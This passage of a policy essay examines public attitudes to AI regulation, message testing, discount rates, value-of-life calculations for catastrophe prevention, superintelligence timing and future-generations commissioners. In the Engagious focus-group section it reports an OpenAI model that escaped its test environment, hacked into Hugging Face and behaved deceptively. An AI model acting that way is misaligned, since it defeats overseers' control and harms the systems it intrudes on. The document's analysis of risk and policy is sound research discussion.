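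The trial does not show that all appeals of this kind fail. Parents read the letters only once, and the comparison group read about the same two futures, which may have affected their views too. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 63-country study in which writing a letter to future generations was among the most effective ways to raise support for climate policy, and writing a letter may take more thought than reading one.

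The glass exercise has a similar weakness. In one online sample, it raised Americans' support for measures to protect future generations by 0.21 standard deviations. In a national sample of about 1,000 people, it raised concern by 0.32 standard deviations but support by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Combining the two samples gives a small positive effect on support of 0.13 standard deviations.

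### Telling people what others support

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about public opinion may work better than trying to make them care more. Americans underestimate both how much others care about future generations and how many support specific proposals. Between 70% and 87% of one national sample supported each of 20 measures to protect future generations. When a second national sample guessed how popular each measure was, the average guesses were 28 to 46 percentage points too low. Democrats and Republicans were about equally mistaken.

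In a further experiment with 796 Americans, researchers showed half the participants charts of actual public support for ten of these measures. Those participants' average estimate of public support rose from 52% to 76%. They also became more supportive themselves, scoring 5.03 on a six-point scale compared with 4.71 in the control group. This difference of 0.37 standard deviations is larger than the effect of the glass exercise in either sample.

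However, the researchers had chosen the 20 most popular measures from a longer list, and the descriptions mostly left out costs. One was a committee to make sure government spending on future generations is honest and successful, which is hard to oppose. People might also have raised their scores to match the majority without becoming any more willing to pay for the measures.

This method works only if most people really are in favour. A campaigner who accurately told voters that Americans rank preventing human extinction below healthcare and law and order might discourage those who think preventing extinction is urgent. She would do better to publicise support for a particular rule that is popular.

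### Testing messages about AI

Campaigners for AI rules have mostly tried to find out which dangers to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

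This method ranks the messages but cannot show whether anybody would act on them. Respondents have to favour some messages and reject others, even if they would ignore all 18 or act on all of them. The average for each theme also depends on only three one-sentence messages. For example, a single unpopular message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the score for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the ranking does not test them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also remind people of death, yet they did better than warnings about extinction.

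The authors want to mobilise the public for AI rules, and they work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which is a reason to check their methods carefully. But they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to come last.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, found something similar in a 2026 randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative to each other, not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes little effort, but it is better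 evidence than a stated intention. The overall figure does not show which harm persuaded people to sign.

In a funding proposal on Manifund, the lab said it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. It listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, which is relevant because environmental harm came top in its test. More importantly, the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues included no environmental theme, which may partly explain why jobs came first there. The finding that extinction comes last is more secure, because it appeared in both countries with different methods.

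A ranking of dangers also doesn't show which policies people would support. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who worry about jobs and children will demand rules against the most severe risks, but they did not test this. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A worried parent might be satisfied with a ban on chatbot companions for children and not ask whether anyone had tested the next frontier model.

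### Moving from present harms to future ones

Campaigners may be able to connect concern about AI's present problems with concern about possible catastrophes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The script that worked with all of them began with present problems, such as job losses, data centres and harm to children. It then described an AI system that had recently escaped its test environment, followed by possible catastrophes, and ended with specific rules, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch off AI in an emergency.

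The real incident seems to have been crucial. In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. It made catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering seem possible.

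Engagious gives no figures for this effect. It changed other parts of the script between rounds and had no control group, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The firm was also trying to build a persuasive case for safety rules. Its findings are useful for designing a proper experiment, but they cannot show how a national electorate would respond.

Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If this holds more widely, supporters of the testing rule do not need to convince people about the risk of extinction first. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation, so a bill that specifies the tests may win more support than one that requires oversight in general terms.

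Mentioning extinction does not seem to distract people from other harms either. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that accounts of existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. So campaigners who worry mainly about extinction do not need to hide that concern. If they talked only about jobs while designing rules for another purpose, they would come close to the esoteric morality that Williams objected to. The sequence that Engagious tested avoids this because people learn what the rules are meant to prevent.

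### Polls on AI in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans already thought AI was worth worrying about, so campaigners did not have to persuade them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The poll was by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers.

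Majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said AI was advancing too quickly in a June poll by YouGov (2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

People can tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction and still rank it below other issues, as Coleman and colleagues found, so that last figure need not contradict the message tests. The Quinnipiac figure doesn't show that 73% of voters would choose a candidate because of that concern.

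Most of these questions also don't mention cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Paying for a data centre is different from paying for safety, but if support for the testing rule were equally sensitive to price, a small cost could reduce a comfortable majority to a minority.

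### Fear for oneself or concern for everyone

Many people who want AI rules are thinking of themselves. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that AI would take jobs, including his own. In March, seven in ten respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to cut jobs. If every supporter of AI rules were like the truck driver, universal moral concern would not help explain public opinion.

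Fear for oneself cannot explain all the support, however. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. They found that 47% of voters were not at all worried about losing their job to AI in the next two years, yet 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. If these figures describe the same voters, at least 23% of voters supported the reporting rule even though they were not at all worried about losing their own job to AI in that period.

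The message test gives the same impression. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and many of these older people have presumably retired. People without children ranked messages about children second. YouGov found that more Americans expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, but Americans were divided on how it would affect their own lives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is less clear on this point, because more people expected AI to have a negative than a positive impact both on society and on themselves.

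But a retired woman who worries about other people's jobs may be thinking of her grandchildren, or of Americans in general. Such partiality fits the evidence better than either selfishness or universal concern. The AP-NORC question was about protecting workers in the United States, and the most successful messages were about children and jobs close to home. Nothing in these polls suggests that many Americans want AI rules for the sake of people in other countries.

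Concern about human extinction does not show whether people care about distant and future people, because extinction would also kill them and their families. A survey respondent who says she is worried about it may be thinking of all humanity or only of her own family.

An experiment could separate these motives by varying who people are told a rule will protect while keeping its cost the same. Researchers could ask people to vote on the testing rule if it cost each household, say, $100 a year. They would tell one randomly chosen group that the rule mainly protects people in their own country over the next ten years, a second group that it mainly protects people abroad, and a third that it mainly protects people born after 2100. A fourth group would hear only the price, to show how many people like regulation or dislike technology companies regardless of who benefits.

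Suppose 60% of the first group voted for the rule, 35% of the second, 30% of the third and 25% of the fourth. Protecting compatriots would add 35 percentage points to support, while protecting foreigners would add 10 and protecting future people 5. If voters had universal moral concern, all three benefits would add about the same amount, provided the groups believed the rule would work equally well and save as many people in each case. The researchers could separate selfishness from partiality by adding a version in which the rule protects compatriots in a distant region.

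Votes in an experiment are only stated intentions. The researchers could make the votes more realistic by letting participants give up part of their payment to support the rule, and by contacting them again a month later. They could also compare people who face different personal risks. If people support AI rules mainly because they fear for their own jobs, truck drivers should support them much more than plumbers of the same age, income and politics.

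The answer would affect which rules a campaigner could realistically propose. Voters who care mainly about their own country might accept the testing rule only while it is cheap, and may also fear that their country will fall behind. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which would protect people in every country even if its supporters cared only about their own.

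## Weighing present costs against future lives in AI policy

An official who appraises the testing rule has to compare what people pay now with deaths the rule may prevent later. Officials usually do this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits. At 1% a year, a life saved next year counts for 1/1.01 of a life saved today, and a life saved in two years for 1/1.01². At that rate, one life saved today counts as much as about 145 lives saved 500 years from now. At 3%, it counts as much as about 2.6 million.

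### Why officials discount

Economists often build the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate, and δ is pure time preference, or how much less people count simply because they live later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) reports that the British government uses 1.5% for δ, 1 for η and 2% for g, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%.

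Universal moral concern rules out only δ, the discount applied to people's welfare just because they live later. If people in 2100 are richer, an extra pound will do less for them than it does for people now, just as it does less for a millionaire than for a cleaner. That is a good reason to discount a future repair bill, but not future deaths, because a rich woman's death is as bad as a poor woman's. If an AI disaster left later generations poorer, g, the growth rate of consumption, would be negative and their losses would count for more.

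Uncertainty can justify some discounting. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, there is a 61% chance that anyone will be alive in 500 years. An impartial official should therefore give benefits at that date about 40% less weight than benefits today. A discount rate of 1% a year would reduce their weight far more, dividing it by about 145.

The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern, reviewing the subject for the British government, set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance of extinction, and his overall rate came to about 1.4%. William Nordhaus objected that this did not fit how people save and invest, and preferred about 5.5%. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth $249,000 today at Stern's rate, but less than $5,000 at Nordhaus's. Stern wanted deep cuts in emissions immediately, while Nordhaus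 wanted modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Impartiality alone does not settle which rate to use, since someone who accepts Stern's δ but doubles his η from 1 to 2 gets a rate of about 2.7%.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is an argument for using lower rates for more distant benefits. Suppose an official thinks 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct, and averages the present values that the two rates give a future benefit. The average corresponds to a rate of 3.9% for a benefit next year, 1.7% for one a century away, and 1.1% for one 500 years away, because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average over long periods. Cordes warns, though, that the exact schedule of rates depends heavily on which rates one thinks possible.

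The White House budget office has changed its recommended discount rate several times. It first recommended 10%, then 7% from 1992. Its 2003 guidance used 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption, and the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. For effects in the 2160s, the new rate fell to 1.1%, according to Bergeson & Campbell. The budget office withdrew the Biden administration's version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At a 7% rate, the deaths of all eight billion people 340 years from now would count for less than one death today.

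### A case that counts only the living

Governments also put a price on small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to save one of them, on average, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would accept for certain death. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) puts the latest figure at $14.2 million.

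In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use such values to argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe this decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

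They propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion and assume it would lower the risk over that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| An American's chance of dying if a catastrophe happens (5 billion deaths among fewer than 9 billion people) | at least 5/9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (5/9 of 0.1 points) | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved (0.055% of 330 million) | 181,500 |
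| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $646 billion |

Most of these choices make the programme look worse than it probably is. The $7 million was the bottom of the official range for 2021, and 7% is the highest rate in the guidance. The calculation also puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share is worth $517 billion.

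The estimate of 0.1 percentage points has much weaker support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They say this seems plausible and that a full defence would need more space. Their best guess is 0.5 points. But the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so if the true reduction in risk were 0.05, its costs would exceed its benefits on the cautious values.

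The calculation is also less informative about AI than it seems, because over 90% of the itemised spending would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. Ord replied that officials should judge each part of such a package separately, because the package can be worth its cost on average even when some parts are not.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI and also starts with the benefits to people alive today. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how much money could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year, or over $2 trillion for the United States. In a third of the simulations,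 however, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges for these assumptions without data on what safety spending achieves, so the average mostly shows how much would be at stake if the spending worked.

### The price of the testing rule

Using Shulman and Thornley's figures, a testing rule that cost the United States $100 billion would break even if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 0.015 percentage points, or one in 6,500. At the current value of $14.2 million per life, half that reduction would be enough.

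Whether testing could achieve this depends first on how large the risk is. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade if spread evenly, so the rule's benefits would match its costs if it removed a seventieth of that 1%. Ord assumed only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, which now looks far too slow, so this decade's share of the risk is probably larger. But someone who values a life at $7 million and sees only a one-in-10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this decade should reject the rule, even if testing would remove all of the risk.

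A country's population matters too. If a country of 60 million people faced the same $100 billion bill, the rule would have to cut the risk by about 0.085 points, because it would protect fewer citizens. Ord made this objection about Britain, which has a fifth of America's population and, by his rough figures, values a life at about a fifth as much. Any given cut in risk would therefore benefit Britain around 25 times less. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the costs. This is sensible in principle, but Ord notes that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain.

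An official who counted foreigners equally would find the rule much easier to justify. A 0.1-point cut saves at least five million lives worldwide, 28 times the American total, and the rule would break even at less than 0.001 points. Under the 2003 guidance, American agencies should concentrate on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. Cordes suggests compromising by counting benefits to foreigners at whatever Americans would pay to provide them. Research suggests they would pay something, but less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit.

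Deaths can also count as costs. Valued at $7 million each, about 14,000 lives are equivalent to $100 billion. If the testing delay held up medical research and 14,000 Americans died as a result, the rule would cost twice as much as budgeted.

### Adding ten trillion future people

Suppose that humanity, if it avoids extinction, will have 100 million births a year for 100,000 years, or 10 trillion in total. Suppose also that the whole 0.1-point cut is in the risk of extinction, a stronger assumption than Shulman and Thornley make. The programme would then save 10 billion future lives in expectation. At $7 million each and with no discounting, those lives would be worth $70,000 trillion, about 600 times what the world produces in a year. If only a tenth of the cut were in the risk of extinction, their value would still be about 60 times annual world output.

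Nobody could pay such a sum, which shows that the value of a statistical life is the wrong tool here. It measures what people give up for small changes in their own risk, so it cannot be used to determine how much a whole society should give up for its descendants. The estimated benefit also depends heavily on the discount rate. At only 1% a year, the 10 trillion people count as 10 billion, and the benefit falls to $70 trillion, less than one year's output.

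Shulman and Thornley think the undiscounted argument demands too much of governments. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept enormous burdens for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction. It might pay researchers large salaries not to work on risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never meet outsiders and train to restart civilisation. To fund these measures, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democracy could adopt such a policy and keep it, because a government that tried would lose most of its voters.

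Shulman and Thornley still see a role for longtermists. Nearly everyone would benefit from preventing catastrophes, but few people have a self-interested reason to campaign for it, because campaigners bear the whole burden and share the benefits with everyone. People who care about the far future may be willing to campaign anyway. They can also persuade others to pay for projects that help later generations but do little for the living, such as refuges where a few people could survive a disaster. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for such projects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise not to push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay, partly to earn other people's trust.

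Ord agrees that politics limits what longtermists can ask for, but denies that counting everyone equally leads to such extremes. People who think that foreigners matter as much as compatriots do not usually conclude that the state may take everything its citizens own and send it abroad. They can accept limits on the sacrifices a government may impose, and so can longtermists. Ord sets a modest target of raising the world's spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold from a very low base, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output. He also thinks leaders may argue for more than voters already want, as they did when they ended slavery. He adds that cost-benefit analysis bores or repels many of the voters it is meant to persuade.

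Thornley replied that a finance ministry can't use limits of this kind to decide when to stop spending. An official with a billion dollars needs to know how much risk the money must remove to be worth spending, and "not too much sacrifice" gives no figure. This is a gap in Ord's position, but filling it with willingness to pay lets present voters set the value of future people, which an impartial standard was supposed to correct.

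### Tiny probabilities

With 10 trillion undiscounted lives at stake, the $100 billion testing rule would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-700-million chance of preventing extinction. In a more extreme example from 2013, which Haggstrom quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He multiplied a chance of one in 100 million by 10 million billion future lives, which gives 100 million lives. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy at the prospect of politicians taking such reasoning literally.

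Nobody can tell a one-in-700-million chance from a one-in-70-billion chance, yet the smaller one would make the rule a hundred times less valuable. A ministry that accepted such figures would end up funding whichever lobbyist claimed the most future lives. Mogensen discussed a related worry with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about whether people should trust thought experiments involving incredibly large numbers at all.

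Ignoring every probability below some threshold would stop the lobbyist, but it would also let small risks add up unchecked. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone. A regulator who ignored risks that small would approve all of them, even though together they would create a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction. It seems better to add up similar risks before applying any threshold, and to demand stronger evidence as the claimed probability gets smaller. The testing rule does not depend on such extreme numbers if Ord's estimates are anywhere near right.

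### Effects that nobody can foresee

Impartial officials also have to consider what a rule will do centuries from now, which they cannot know. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that this ignorance is sometimes harmless. Helping a stranger across the road may change whom he meets and so who is born, but there is no more reason to expect a future tyrant to be born if he is helped than if he is not, so these possibilities cancel out. Ignorance is a harder problem when there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

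Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. Work might move to military programmes or less careful countries. Hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. The machinery for enforcing a pause might even help create a global tyranny. These outcomes could affect people for centuries, as could the disasters a pause might prevent.

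Suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction to a rise of 0.05. If there could be 10 trillion future lives, the pause might save 10 billion of them or lose five billion. The known effects on living people are tiny by comparison. Mogensen has argued that an impartial donor may be unable to say even whether buying malaria nets does more good than granting the wishes of sick children, because nobody knows how the effects on population and wealth add up over the centuries. An official in the same position could not use the impartial standard to decide whether to support the pause.

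This objection is stronger against a long pause than against testing. Tests produce information, and a parliament can repeal the rule if it works badly. Still, the official has to give some reason to think a rule that helps this decade will not do harm later. Shulman and Thornley largely avoid the problem by ending their calculation after ten years.

### A future cut short by other risks

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the aim of helping future people but thinks longtermists often overestimate how many there will be. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction this century, it may face one in later centuries too, and people who survived the present danger would then only face another.

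In a simple model of extinction risk, humanity has the same chance of extinction every century, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. If that chance is 20%, the expected number of centuries is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + ..., or four. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the total to five. If the chance is 1%, the total would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is exactly one century of human life in both cases, so in this model a higher level of risk does not make safety work more valuable.

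With 10 billion births a century and a risk of 20%, cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 50 million future lives instead of 10 billion, or 200 times fewer. This is still about six times the eight million living people whom the same cut would save, so future people's claims are weaker on this argument but not negligible.

Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or two and the yearly risk then falls close to zero, the future could still be very long. Thorstad regards such a low risk as an extreme assumption. Mathers, in an online discussion, is less sure that it is extreme but sympathises with Thorstad's broader complaint that if critics keep finding ways the estimates could be wildly wrong, people should eventually stop trusting them. The risk would also have to stay low for thousands of years, and few institutions have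 lasted even one thousand. Some people expect advanced AI to keep the risk low, but this makes the value of surviving AI depend on an optimistic forecast about AI.

### Decisions that depend on future people

Counting future people does little to change the case for a fairly cheap testing rule. If the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate, the interests of living citizens are enough to justify the rule, and if testing does not work, counting more potential beneficiaries does not justify it. The discount rate is not decisive either, because even a 7% annual rate only about halves the value of benefits ten years away.

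Counting future people affects recommended spending more when the case for spending is doubtful. When Jones added one future generation as large as the present population, the average recommended spending rose from 8.1% to 18.4% of national income, and the share of simulations that recommended spending nothing fell from 33% to 15%. The case for building refuges also depends almost entirely on future people, because refuges would save few people now alive.

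Future lives make the greatest difference to how long people should wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his paper, Bostrom counts only existing people and assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure ageing and raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. On those assumptions, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. Waiting is often better still because safety research can lower the risk, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, his formula gives an optimal wait of about eight months.

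When the 10 trillion future people are counted, a year's delay still loses about 62 million lives, but the first year also removes two percentage points of extinction risk, which is worth 200 billion lives. Waiting remains worthwhile for 77 years, until the yearly fall in risk drops to about 0.0006 percentage points. Even with Thorstad's four or five centuries in place of 100,000 years, the best wait is about 26 years. These figures leave out all the ways a pause could backfire, but they cast doubt on Shulman and Thornley's claim that a policy based on present interests would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one. They argue that the best safety measures are cheap and that extra spending soon achieves little. That may be true of laboratory safety or research grants, but it is much less convincing if the most effective measure is delay, which does great harm to people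 alive today.

Discounting does not always favour haste. In Bostrom's model, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because people who discount the future care less about the centuries they might gain and more about surviving the next few decades. People's own preferences might lengthen the wait further. Haggstrom objects that many people care about later generations, that hardly anyone would accept a large risk of universal death for a chance to live to 1,000, and that Bostrom never mentions asking for their consent. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not call it correct to count only existing people, but that this view might form part of a more plausible one. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) uses a similar calculation to reach the worrying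 conclusion that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

A decision to give AI systems permanent control of public institutions would also look different. In the earlier example, fast automation makes people richer for a century but leaves those alive in 2350 worse off. At a 7% discount rate, a loss of $3 trillion in 2350 counts for about $900 today, so an appraisal under the current American guidance would approve the fast policy almost regardless of its effect on people in 2350.

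## Giving future people a representative in law and in companies

An appraisal that values a $3 trillion loss in 2350 at $900 can pass through a ministry unopposed, because nobody who will bear the loss is alive to object. Under a mandate, somebody has the job of objecting for them. If parliament creates an office for this, the office's staff will look for long-term harms because that is their job, even if few voters have universal moral concern. But parliament can usually abolish the office, and may want to once it starts to delay projects that voters or companies want.

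### Commissioners, ombudsmen and committees

| Body | Strongest power | Who could weaken it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner (2001–2006) | Delaying legislation | Parliament | Ended after one term |
| Hungary's ombudsman (from 2008) | Investigating from an independent office | A two-thirds majority in parliament | Became a deputy in a merged office in 2012 |
| Wales's commissioner (from 2016) | Reviews that public bodies must follow or answer | The ministers who appoint and fund the post | Survives, with mixed results |
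| Finland's committee (from 1993) | Reporting to parliament | Parliament | Survives, with no power to block anything |

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the post of Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. It requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, and now covers 55 bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government. The commissioner can advise them, do research and, under section 20, formally review whether a body is taking proper account of the long term. The body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow the review's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or prefers another course of action. If it doesn't follow them, it must publish its reasons.

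The current commissioner, Derek Walker, told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that his power to review public bodies was not strong but was the strongest he had. According to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), commissioners had used it only twice by March 2026, both times under Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. Walker's website now lists another review, *Section 20 Review* (2026), on Project Ynni. Howe said that threatening a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act.

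Money limits the commissioner as much as the law does. The commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Reviews are expensive, and Howe said that commissioners relied on ministers to pay for them. Ministers can therefore underfund an investigation into their own government. The committee wants the next Welsh Government to consider changing the law so that the Senedd appoints and funds the commissioner.

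The Act's effects are hard to identify. In 2019 the Welsh Government cancelled a motorway around Newport that Howe had opposed, but the first minister cited cost and environmental damage, and he might have cancelled it without the Act. The Auditor General for Wales found that the Act was changing conversations and some decisions, but not the whole system. Campaigners told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Walker reports in his briefing *Cymru Can* (2026) that public bodies have adopted 22% of the recommendations in his 2025 report and accepted another 30%. Those figures don't show how many of the recommendations were difficult to follow.

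The committee thinks the next government should consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. Howe wanted a narrower power to go to court when a body fails to comply with a review. Others, including parts of the health service, fear that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking. But the campaign group Climate Cymru told the same committee that box-ticking was already common, which weakens that objection.

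AI is a focus of Commissioner Walker's strategy for 2023 to 2030, with attention to human rights and fairness, according to Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024). In November 2026, he asked for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the country has national guidance and safeguards, as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. A countryside charity backed him two weeks later. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, describes the aim of the pause as assessing the centres' combined effect on the environment.

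The Welsh Government can refuse the commissioner's proposed pause. If it agreed, the pause would protect Welsh land and electricity supplies but would do little about dangerous models, because a developer could train the same model in another country. The commissioner has sensibly focused on the part of AI policy that Wales controls, but that part is small. His mandate is also mainly for the people of Wales, though one of the Act's seven goals is a "globally responsible" country.

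Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He ran an independent office until January 2012, when a new law merged it with others and reduced his post to that of a deputy with a staff of four. Fülöp resigned that year. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the merged office (AJBH), points out that the deputy must still be elected by two-thirds of parliament and can still start investigations. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights group, sees the merger as an early step in the government's capture of the institutions meant to check it. The two-thirds rule gave Fülöp little protection, because the governing party had won two-thirds of the seats in 2010.

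Israel's commissioner could delay legislation. Two academics told the Senedd committee that this power led to the post's abolition after a single term, and they warned against making commissioners too strong. The pattern is worrying for anyone who wants a future generations office to be able to stop an AI release. But it rests on two cases, and Hungary's government weakened many institutions at the same time, so Fülöp might have lost his office even if he had antagonized no one.

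Finland avoids the problem by giving the job to members of parliament. The Committee for the Future's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) explains that the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term choices in each electoral period. The committee then prepares a response. Framtidsutskottet's *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1 Strategisk omvärldsanalys och scenarier för 2045* (2026) lists the 16 other committees that parliament invited to submit statements for the latest round, which includes scenarios for 2045. The committee also published Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues' *Societal transformations 2026* (2026), an AI-assisted survey of 100 technologies that might change society by 2045.

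This arrangement has lasted more than 30 years, probably in part because it threatens nobody. What the committee's members learn can affect how they vote on laws. But they answer to living voters, and nothing obliges them to side with future people when their interests conflict. In *Future generations don't have a vote*, Walker asks for a similar committee in Wales to work alongside his own office.

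In September 2024, governments at the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They promised to take the interests of people not yet born into account, but the declaration is not legally binding. It took note of a proposal for a special envoy and scheduled a review for the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026) reports that the UN has since created the envoy's post. An envoy can lobby governments but cannot make the United States or China test an AI model.

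### People who speak for 2060

Researchers in Japan have tried having ordinary people represent future generations. In Future Design, an approach developed by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others, some participants in a discussion pretend to belong to a later generation and argue for its interests.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of giving future people a representative. Groups of three chose between two payments. The larger one gave them 900 yen more but reduced what the next group could earn by 900 yen. The smaller payment was chosen by 28% of groups without a representative and 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later groups.

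Giving one person the role of representative changed many groups' decisions without requiring everyone in the group to care more. The effect was much larger than most exercises for widening concern have produced. However, 40% of groups took the larger payment, the sums were small, and the "future" people were other participants in the experiment. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

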